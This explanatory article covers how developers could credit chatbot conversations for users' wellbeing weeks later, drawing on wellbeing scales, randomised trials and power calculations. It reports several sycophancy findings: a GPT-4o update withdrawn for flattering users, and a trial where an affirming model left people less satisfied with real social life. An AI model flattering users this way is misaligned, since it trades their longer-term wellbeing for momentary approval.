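# Credit assignment for wellbeing outcomes observed weeks or months after conversations

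## What it means to credit a conversation for later wellbeing

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later result, and how much each contributed. It arises whenever a long series of decisions ends in a single outcome. A chess player who loses on move 60, for example, has to find the move that lost the game. People talk to AI chatbots about their work and their worries, and developers may want those conversations to leave people better off weeks or months later. A questionnaire can measure how people are doing by then, but it is much harder to work out how the conversations affected them.

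A hypothetical user, Ruth, has 300 exchanges with an assistant over eight weeks, each made up of one message and one reply. She asks about spreadsheets, dinner, a job application and a long quarrel with her sister. She scores 60 out of 100 on a short wellbeing survey before the first exchange and 68 after the last. The second score is a wellbeing outcome, a measurement of how a person's life or mood is going, taken some time after the conversations. The outcome window is the time between a conversation and the wellbeing outcome used to judge it. It is eight weeks for Ruth's first exchange and perhaps an hour for her last. Does the assistant deserve credit for the eight-point rise, and if so, for which replies?

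### The questionnaires

Ruth's survey is the World Health Organization-Five Well-Being Index, or WHO-5. The official text from WHO (2024) asks how often, over the last two weeks, a person has felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and has had a daily life full of interesting things. Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, and the sum times four gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 is the suggested sign of poor wellbeing. (The licence covers non-commercial use only, so a chatbot company would have to ask permission.)

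*Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) reports a mean WHO-5 score of 67.6 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 23 in a representative German sample of 2,515 people. The SD measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean. Means differ between populations more than SDs do. For example, *Assessing mental well-being in a Sinhala speaking Sri Lankan population* reports a mean of 56 and an SD of 23.9.

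A scale should also produce roughly the same score twice when nothing has changed. Test-retest reliability expresses this as a correlation, where 1 means that a second round of answers ranks and spaces people exactly as the first did. Schougaard, de Thurah and colleagues (2018), in *Test-retest reliability and measurement error of the Danish WHO-5 Well-being Index*, had 554 epilepsy outpatients answer twice, a median of 22 days apart, and found a reliability of 0.81, which leaves a standard error of 8.5 points on each score. A change involves two scores, so its error is larger by a factor of √2, and 95% confidence requires a further factor of 1.96. One person's score therefore has to move 8.5 × √2 × 1.96, or about 24 points, before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. Ruth's score moved eight points, and even the 10-point change that *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*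 gives as clinically relevant is less than half of the 24 needed.

The Danish figure has weaknesses. Only 34% of the patients answered both times, and nobody asked them whether their mood had changed in between, so some of what the figure counts as error may be ordinary changes in mood. The distinction matters little to a developer, because the chatbot causes neither the error nor these ordinary changes.

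Another common scale, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered a person over the last two weeks, and higher scores are worse. It suits a clinic better than a general user base. In *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9*, Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,519 people in Germany and found that 41% scored zero and 79% scored four or less. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites five points as a clinically relevant change, and that 79% could not improve by that much. The retest correlation of 0.84 that *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* cites covers only 48 hours, so it doesn't show how stable scores are over weeks.

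The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, each scored 1 to 4. Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022), in *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, pooled five studies and found a retest correlation of 0.83 within a month. They also judged that two of the items, one of them "I am an outgoing person", do not measure loneliness. *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) reports a correlation of 0.73 for the original version over two months, which is close to Ruth's eight weeks. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports the same figure for the later version over a year. Typical scores are harder to establish. The mean and SD below come from university students in Shiraz, Iran, in *The Effect of Loneliness on Social Networking Sites Use*, so they are only a rough guide for anyone else.

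People completing the Satisfaction With Life Scale rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", on a seven-point scale. They judge their life as a whole, whereas the WHO-5 covers only the past two weeks, but their scores are not much more stable over time. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025) lists retest correlations from earlier studies of 0.81 at four weeks and 0.70 at ten weeks, and reports 0.66 after six years in its own sample.

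| Scale | Range | Mean and SD | Retest correlation | A tenth of an SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO-5 | 0–100, high is good | 67.6 and 23 | 0.81 at about three weeks | 2.3 points |
| PHQ-9 | 0–27, low is good | about 2.7 and 3.9, calculated from the percentiles in Kliem and colleagues | 0.84 at two days | 0.4 points |
| UCLA loneliness | 20–80, low is good | 40.4 and 10.8 | 0.73 at two months | 1.1 points |
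| Satisfaction With Life | 5–35, high is good | 27.0 and 5.2 | 0.70 at ten weeks | 0.5 points |

The last column is there because researchers usually report a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' means divided by the SD of the outcome. A d of 0.1 on the WHO-5 is 2.3 points, but the smallest possible change in one person's score is four points, when one answer moves by one step. An effect of that size can therefore only be a difference between group averages, with somewhat more people in one group choosing a higher answer.

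Choosing a scale also means choosing what counts as doing well. In the German sample, the WHO-5 correlated at −0.54 with a three-item version of the loneliness scale, so the two share about 29% of their variance. A chatbot could plausibly improve one score while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

### Why developers want a later signal

A chatbot's policy is its rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. In a language model, the rule gives each possible reply a probability, which is very low for most replies, and the system draws one reply according to those probabilities. Training shifts the probabilities, so a developer can make replies like reply 140 in Ruth's history more or less likely in similar conversations, for every user, but can't change the reply Ruth already received.

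In reinforcement learning, a training procedure changes the model to increase a number called the reward. Each reply the model produces receives a reward, and the procedure makes replies that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. The procedure works without any information about why a reply scored well. It can therefore be used very widely, but it also reinforces a reply that scored well by luck as strongly as one that earned the same score on merit.

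Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on people's judgements. In the standard method, raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from this model, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the chatbot they started with. They can also add feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Credit assignment is nearly trivial here because each judgement refers to a specific reply and arrives soon after it.

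But the judgement only records what somebody thought of the reply when they read it. Ruth may well click thumbs-up when the assistant takes her side against her sister, but she clicks before the phone call that follows, so her rating can't reflect how the call goes. The best-known failure of this kind is probably the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

Asking about mood instead of approval doesn't solve this problem if the question comes right after the conversation. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people hold five-minute conversations with a chatbot and 193 people write journal entries on the same topics. Everyone then rated how happy they felt at that moment. Ratings were higher after the chats, and the gap was widest for gloomy topics such as depression and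 guilt. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases, and on the negative topics users' own messages became more positive as the conversation went on. A model trained on that rating would presumably learn to be upbeat with sad people. The rating doesn't show whether this helps them two months later, and randomised trials that measured effects after weeks have mostly found small ones.

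### What "caused" means here

Suppose the developer has two versions of the assistant, A and B. Write Y(A) for the score Ruth would get at week eight after using version A, and Y(B) for the score she would get after using version B. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of A rather than B on Ruth is the difference:

effect = Y(A) − Y(B)

Ruth used version A, so Y(A) is 68. Nobody will ever observe Y(B). If Y(B) would have been 64, version A left her score four points higher than version B would have, and she would have gained the other four points with either version. If Y(B) would have been 72, version A left her score four points lower than version B would have, even though she improved. The definition does not use her starting score of 60, which is why a before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading.

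Crediting a conversation for later wellbeing always means comparing it with an alternative. Heffner and colleagues compared chatting with journaling, so their result doesn't show how chatting compares with phoning a friend or doing nothing. Chatters also had three longer conversations, while journalers wrote twelve one-minute entries, so the result may partly reflect that difference in format.

Randomisation gets round the missing half, though only for averages. Say the developer assigns 20,000 users to A or B by lottery. Each of the two groups is an arm. The lottery takes no notice of who has just found a job or lost a parent, so the arms contain about the same mix of people, and the average score in arm B is a fair estimate of what the people in arm A would have scored with version B. In symbols, with E for the average over all users:

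average score in arm A − average score in arm B ≈ E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)] = E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

Without the lottery, the first step fails because people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may be lonelier to begin with, and a comparison with light users would wrongly attribute that loneliness to the chatbot. The lottery also requires that users in one arm don't affect users in the other, and that the people who answer the survey are comparable across arms. Even then, the effect on Ruth remains unknown, because an average gain of one point could mean that everyone gained one point, or that half the users gained ten and the other half lost eight.

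### Two questions about credit

The change in Ruth's score could be due to the chatbot, the rest of her life, or both. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot can show the average effect of one version relative to the other, but not its effect on Ruth in particular. To measure the effect of the chatbot compared with no chatbot, the developer has to include a group without access to it.

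The same experiment provides little evidence about which replies earned the chatbot's share of the credit, because the two versions differ in all 300 replies at once. The effect of reply 140 is still the difference in final scores between Ruth's actual history and one that is identical up to reply 139, has a different reply 140, and then unfolds over the remaining weeks. But a different reply changes what Ruth types next, so replies 141 to 300 change as well. With only two candidate replies at each turn, Ruth lives through just one of 2^300 possible histories, or about 2 × 10^90.

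The effects of individual replies don't have to add up to their combined effect. Suppose the assistant suggests in week two that a user call her sister, and in week five talks her out of cancelling the visit the sisters arranged. The visit raises her wellbeing score by four points. It would not have happened if either reply had been missing, so each reply has an effect of four points, and so do the two together. Any rule for dividing the credit in cases like this has to rely on a convention.

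A developer who only needs to choose between two finished versions can stop at the first question. Training individual replies on the score requires answering both, and a poorly designed procedure will skip the first. For example, spreading Ruth's eight-point rise evenly over her exchanges gives each reply about 0.03 points, including the replies about dinner, and credits the replies with whatever part of the rise came from her new job.

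### Delayed, sparse and noisy

Wellbeing outcomes are delayed, sparse and noisy. Any of these difficulties can occur without the others, though people tend to conflate them.

Delay is the wait between the action and the result. A vaccine trial that gives one injection and measures antibodies a month later involves delay, but no doubt about which action to credit. With a chatbot, the developer learns nothing from Ruth's first week until week eight, by which time a newer version may have replaced the one she used. Delay also means that only lasting effects count. The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks. If Ruth's exchanges are evenly spread, about 75 of them fall in that period, and the other 225 can influence her score only through something that persisted, such as a habit or a mended relationship.

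Sparsity is a shortage of results relative to actions, such as one score for 300 replies. Chess results are also sparse, because a single win or loss covers every move, but they are perfectly accurate. Chess programs make up for the sparsity by playing millions of games against themselves. Ruth can't repeat her eight weeks, and asking her more often helps only partly, because a daily survey would still cover about five replies at a time and would soon annoy her.

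Noise is variation in the score that has nothing to do with the action. Even a thumbs-up, which is immediate and tied to one reply, can be noisy because people misclick and have moods. In wellbeing scores, much of the noise comes from other events in people's lives. Hinz and colleagues followed 4,999 adults in Leipzig for six years, and their average life satisfaction changed by 0.05 points. Individual changes had an SD of 4.3 points, not far below the SD of 5.2 points between people at the start. Averaging over many users reduces this kind of noise, provided it affects both arms equally.

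## What randomised studies have found weeks after chatbot use

Averaging over many users gives a developer the chatbot's average effect, and several large randomised trials published since 2025 indicate how big that effect usually is. In trials that compared versions of a general-purpose model, users' emotional health after two to four weeks was nearly the same across versions. Products built to improve wellbeing had larger effects, often around 0.3 SD after a month or more, but mostly in comparison with people who received nothing.

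Most of the trials ended with a survey at about the time people stopped using the chatbot. Only a few researchers followed up later to see which effects remained.

### Versions of a general-purpose model

Ideally, a developer choosing between versions A and B would consult a trial in which people used two versions of the same model for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind that varied how friendly the model was. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a trait when added to it. They made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions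 and talked about itself, while the most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal.

The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version of the model, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy debates, and whether the model could access their earlier chats.

People rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, they rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By session 20 the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the warm versions and risen slowly for the cold ones. Over the whole month, people felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but their mood after talking to the warm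 versions declined by 0.12 points per session.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose in every arm, though much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end of the month, those with a warm version were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Over the same month, however, people felt less and less understood by the model.

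None of this showed up in the wellbeing questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues gave these before and after the month and combined the answers into an emotional health score (depression, anxiety and the WHO-5) and a social health score (loneliness and social connectedness). The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Each interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

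A difference of 0.05 SD is a little over one point on the WHO-5. If either style is better for emotional health on average, the advantage after a month is probably tiny. Based on the attachment data, there may be differences between people that this average doesn't show. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

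The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect than the model's warmth. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01). To test whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single conversation and answered the same questionnaires a month later. People who talked about politics for a month were 0.09 SD better off than this group, while people who talked about emotional topics were about the same (0.01 SD). This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing harm.

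That comparison is much weaker than the others, because nobody randomly assigned people to the month-long or the one-conversation study. Both drew on the same pool of participants, but those who sign up for 21 sessions may differ from those who sign up for one. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that people were about twice as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after one conversation. The paper gives the interval for the 0.09 as 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is presumably a misprint.

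*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of varying how much a chatbot agrees with its users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI for three weeks. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could be harmful, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for Ruth's conversations about spreadsheets and dinner.

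After talking to the sycophantic version, people felt better and more understood. But over the three weeks, they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people as before, so the change seems to have been in how they experienced that time. The three versions did not differ in their effect on affective wellbeing, which is how good or bad people generally feel.

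The drop in social satisfaction deserves some caution. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, and of their four main outcomes, only people's inclination to take personal problems to the AI instead of to friends and family clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral arms (d = 0.19). For weekly outcomes, they calculated d by dividing the difference between arms by the SD of participants' averages over the weeks. These averages vary less than single answers, so the d values are larger than the same difference would produce in a trial with one final survey.

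Following up with people after a single conversation is a cleaner test of whether effects last. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and answered questions again two to three weeks later. Most participants asked for advice about health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies.

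Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure built from ten questionnaires (−0.15 to −0.03; the units are roughly SDs). At the follow-up the gap was 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), so the initial disadvantage of dwelling on a problem had gone, but no benefit had appeared. About 76% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it, so the lack of benefit wasn't because people ignored the chatbot. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of chat helped equally or neither helped at all.

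Luettgau and colleagues also tried eight versions of the advice prompt, made by switching three features on or off. Neither instructions to follow safe practice nor instructions to give actionable advice made a lasting difference to wellbeing. Giving the model personal details, such as the participant's questionnaire answers, raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). A developer might hope for an effect of about that size from a modest improvement, but this one may not be reliable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on emotional or social health over a month. However, the two features are different, and a good questionnaire may give a model more information than a few short chats.

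Without random assignment, the same data would be misleading. People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than people who didn't, but in the hobby group, people who followed whatever suggestions came up improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. A developer who saw only the advice group would probably credit the advice for the first difference. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions and feel better later, whatever the suggestion was.

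### Using an assistant or going without

Two versions of a chatbot can lead to the same wellbeing outcomes because neither has any effect, or because both help or harm to the same degree. Researchers can only tell which is true by including a group that doesn't use a chatbot.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI assistants away from people who already relied on them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and used a browser extension to block 36 addresses of AI services. About half of the participants, chosen at random, lost access for 14 days, and the rest lost it for one day. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of their conversations concerned relationships.

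Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among the long abstainers than among the controls. The abstainers also saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). Some described asking family for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the assistant. Two weeks after the blocks ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Emotional state did not differ significantly between the groups during the intervention or at the follow-up, when the estimate was 0.08 SD in the abstainers' favour.

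The estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but the data are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. The p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the earlier estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 for the later one. The abstainers also reported using AI less than the controls did after regaining access, so the later estimate may partly reflect continuing lower use. All participants knew how long they had gone without AI. They had also all been willing to give it up for $40 a week, and people who would refuse that offer might miss it more.

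Still, this is the best evidence that an ordinary work assistant can affect a wellbeing outcome weeks later. Mood did not detectably change over two weeks without AI, so a developer who measured only mood would have missed the effect.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but a study of this size could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this is a correlation within the chatbot group and depends on people's own judgement of what had affected them.

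OpenAI and MIT ran a much larger trial of general chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). The trial followed 981 people for four weeks, covered more than 300,000 messages, and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano point out that it had no group without a chatbot. It can therefore compare different ways of using a chatbot, but it can't compare using one with not using one.

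### Products built to improve wellbeing

The larger effects come from trials of purpose-built products, which aim at a particular outcome, often in people who have a particular problem. People mostly use general assistants for tasks that have little to do with how they feel.

In one of the largest of these studies, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a breakup chatbot called overit. They recruited 254 adults in the US and UK whose breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average. The treatment group had one conversation of about 20 minutes, in which the chatbot followed a script to draw out a painful belief about the breakup, question it and help the person consider other interpretations. The control group only filled in surveys.

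Menzel and colleagues report that after seven days, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the treatment group and 3.7 in the control group (d = 0.70). In a survey they added later, about 36 days after the conversation, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points (d = 0.26). The treated group had kept its gains, but the controls had closed more than half of the gap on their own. A developer who measured after a week would therefore credit the conversation with about twice as much improvement as one who measured after five weeks, although each estimate would be correct for its own outcome window.

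These d values are also high because Menzel and colleagues divided by the SD of the changes in score, which was smaller than the SD of the scores themselves. Dividing by the SD of the starting scores gives about 0.51 at seven days and 0.24 at 36 days. The treatment group also saw a personalised "recovery score" in the app that the controls didn't. Comparing a conversation with a survey can't show whether the script was necessary or whether any sympathetic chat would have had the same effect.

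For people without a specific problem, the evidence is more modest. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 486 US students access to Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot with mood check-ins and suggested activities, and put the rest on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings than the controls at week four (d = 0.23) and week six (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

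The Flourish loneliness result and the apparently conflicting one from Zhao and colleagues, where people became less lonely without AI, both fit the idea that contact with people is what matters. Flourish suggests things to do with other people, such as complimenting someone, while a work assistant can remove the need to ask anyone. The Flourish result needs independent confirmation because two of the study's authors work for the company and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

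The most encouraging evidence of lasting effects comes from a randomised trial in Mexico, reported by Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. The trial tested an AI-powered mental health app among 1,964 women with mild to severe distress. Access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 SD over six months, and the women also slept better and missed less work. According to the longer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026), use was high in the first month and then declined. If the gains lasted as use fell, they would suggest that conversations with an AI can do good for months. Some of the benefit may have come from psychotherapy, which women with the app were more likely to seek, but Angelucci and colleagues conclude that this explains only a minority of it.

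By contrast, a year-long trial of a chatbot for new mothers found no mental health benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the study, which was published in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the US who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health, and half joined a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher than the book club group on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire (−0.77 to 0.96), and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (−1.05 to 0.59).

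The PHQ-9 result amounts to a benefit of about 0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.27, using the SD of 3.9 from the German survey by Kliem and colleagues. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as in Mexico. Participants had little room to improve, because their median PHQ-9 score was only 3 at the start. The book club may also have narrowed the gap, since it came with free books and optional contact with staff.

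Within the Rosie group, people who used the chatbot more scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety. Participants chose how much to use it, and anxious parents may have more questions.

Another chatbot for new mothers did much better than Rosie in a trial with a different design. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested Woebot, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* reports a sample of 184 women who had screened positive for symptoms, and large improvements over a waiting list at two and six weeks. Compared with Rosie's trial, Woebot's had participants with more room to improve, a product designed as treatment, a weaker comparison and a shorter follow-up. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but the two trials alone can't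 show which did.

Some trials have also compared purpose-built products with other treatments, not only with a waiting list. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a trial in which 995 distressed students in Israel used a conversational AI called Kai for 12 weeks, attended group therapy or waited. The Kai users had lower anxiety at 12 weeks than the students in face-to-face therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

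### Immediate and later results compared

The table lists the effects that are available in SD units or easy to convert to them. A positive number means the group named first was doing better, so less loneliness or distress counts as positive. Brackets show 95% intervals where the papers report them or give the numbers needed to calculate them.

| Comparison | Trial | Outcome and timing | Effect (SD) |
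| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Versions of a general model** | | | |
| Warm or cold model | Kirk and colleagues | Emotional health, end of four weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Warm or cold model | Kirk and colleagues | Social health, end of four weeks | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| With or without personal details | Luettgau and colleagues | Wellbeing, two to three weeks after one chat | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
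| Sycophantic or neutral model | Ibrahim and colleagues | Social satisfaction, over three weeks | −0.20 |
| **Topics of conversation** | | | |
| Emotional or political | Kirk and colleagues | Emotional health, end of four weeks | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Advice or hobbies | Luettgau and colleagues | Wellbeing, two to three weeks after one chat | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| **Going without AI** | | | |
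| 14 days or one day without | Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, during the two weeks | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| 14 days or one day without | Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, two weeks afterwards | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| 14 days or one day without | Zhao and colleagues | Emotional state, two weeks afterwards | 0.08, not significant |
| **Purpose-built products** | | | |
| Flourish or waiting list | Cachia and colleagues | Positive feelings, week six | 0.33 |
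| overit or surveys only | Menzel and colleagues | Breakup distress, seven days | 0.70 |
| overit or surveys only | Menzel and colleagues | Breakup distress, about 36 days | 0.26 |
| Access to a mental health app or none | Angelucci and colleagues | Mental health, over six months | 0.3 |
| Rosie or book club | Gallagher | PHQ-9, 12 months | 0.06 (−0.15 to 0.27) |

The top rows are the relevant ones for a developer comparing two versions of a general assistant. They suggest planning for a difference of about 0.05 SD on a general wellbeing score. The 0.3 from Mexico is a poor guide because it measures the effect of having a mental health app at all on already distressed women.

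Immediate and later measurements disagreed most clearly about the effect of conversation topic. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters liked the model 3.9 points more than those who discussed politics, but a month later their emotional health was slightly worse. The disagreement was milder for warm and cold models, where early ratings favoured warmth but later questionnaires showed no advantage for either style. A pleasant ten-minute conversation has some value in itself, but a developer couldn't treat it as evidence that users would be better off over the following month.

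The study of sycophancy fits the same pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues had a separate group of 500 people briefly try all three versions and choose one to continue with. Of these, 55% chose the sycophantic version, even though three weeks of using it had left other participants less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks of using the neutral one.

Immediate measurements don't always favour the chatbot, however. If Luettgau and colleagues had stopped measuring on the first day, they would have concluded that advice was worse than small talk. Zhao and colleagues found that the abstainers felt more competent and more autonomous than the controls two weeks after the trial (0.18 SD each), although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended.

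It might help to ask people whether a conversation was useful instead of whether they enjoyed it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings were a better guide to the later results than likeability ratings. They showed no difference between warm and cold models, and over the month they were 4.3 points lower for emotional topics than for political ones. Both findings match the direction of the later results. But participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful too, so a developer who trained on helpfulness could still end up with the version that made people less happy with their friends.

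## How many users it takes to tell two model versions apart

The trials of general-purpose models suggest planning for a difference of about 0.05 SD between two versions. An experiment that is too small will usually fail to detect a difference of that size, and when it does detect one, the estimate will usually be too large.

Suppose version B really is better than version A by d, and n users in each arm answer the survey. By chance, the people in one arm will be doing slightly better than those in the other, so the measured difference would vary if the developer repeated the experiment. The SD of this difference across repeats is the standard error. For a score with an SD of 1, it equals √(2/n), or 0.045 with 1,000 users per arm, which is almost as large as the effect.

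Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two identical versions would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the true difference is d. The usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its mean:

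d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of users per arm. One refinement makes it smaller. Users' scores before the experiment partly predict their scores afterwards, and the developer can subtract the predicted part. If the two scores have a correlation of r, this removes a share r² of the variance:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (1 − r²) / d²

| True difference (d) | On the WHO-5 | Users per arm, r = 0 | Users per arm, r = 0.7 |
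| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 6.9 points | 170 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 points | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 points | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 points | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 points | 157,000 | 80,000 |

Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many users. A few hundred people are enough to test a purpose-built app against a waiting list, but far too few to compare two versions of an assistant.

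### Getting more from each user

Baseline adjustment probably reduces the required sample the most for the effort involved. A correlation of 0.7 between baseline and outcome scores is realistic for an outcome window of about two months, and it halves the number of users needed while adding only one survey. Users have to answer that survey before they start using their assigned version, or the adjustment could remove part of the effect.

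A more reliable questionnaire would also reduce the number of users needed. If a scale has a reliability of 0.81, as the WHO-5 did in Denmark, 19% of the variance in its scores is error. Error also weakens the correlation between the two surveys. A scale with no error would have 19% less variance and raise r from 0.7 to about 0.86, which would cut the sample by 60%.

Averaging the answers from several follow-up surveys removes some of the measurement error. With k follow-ups, all correlated at r with each other and with the baseline, the term (1 − r²) becomes (1 + (k − 1)r)/k − r². Four follow-ups at r = 0.7 reduce it from 0.51 to about 0.29, so detecting 0.05 SD takes about 1,800 users per arm instead of 3,200. In one trial, Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from 625 people for two weeks. They surveyed everyone once beforehand and four times during the two weeks, and their p-value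 for loneliness implies a standard error of 0.045. Matching that with one survey and no baseline would have taken nearly 1,000 people per arm.

The average of several surveys is a slightly different outcome, however. If a benefit appears only in week eight, averaging surveys from weeks two, four, six and eight will reduce the measured benefit to a quarter of its size.

### Versions that differ in only some conversations

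In the formula, d is the average effect over everyone in the experiment. Suppose versions A and B differ only when a user describes a family quarrel, and a tenth of users ever do. An effect of 0.1 SD on those users is an effect of 0.01 SD overall. Detecting it takes 157,000 users per arm, about a hundred times the 1,600 needed for an overall effect of 0.1 SD.

The standard solution is triggered analysis, which *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes as common practice for features that reach few users. The developer compares only the users whom the change could have affected, then multiplies the difference by those users' share of all users to get the overall effect. In this example, 1,600 such users per arm would be enough. The developer would have to assign about 16,000 users to each arm to find them, but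 could survey only those who qualify.

Leaving users out of the analysis is valid only if the change didn't affect them. The online retailer Wayfair checked this in an experiment with AI summaries of product reviews. The effect was 0.20% among the 34% of customers who encountered the summaries. If the other customers were unaffected, the overall effect would be about 0.07%, which is close to what Wayfair measured across all customers.

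The developer also has to identify affected users in the same way in both arms, using information that the version can't have changed. If version B is more sympathetic, its users may bring it more quarrels, and those who discuss quarrels with B will then differ from those who discuss them with A. The developer can avoid this problem by selecting users based on what they talked about before the experiment, or on their first message about a quarrel, provided that the versions behave identically until that message.

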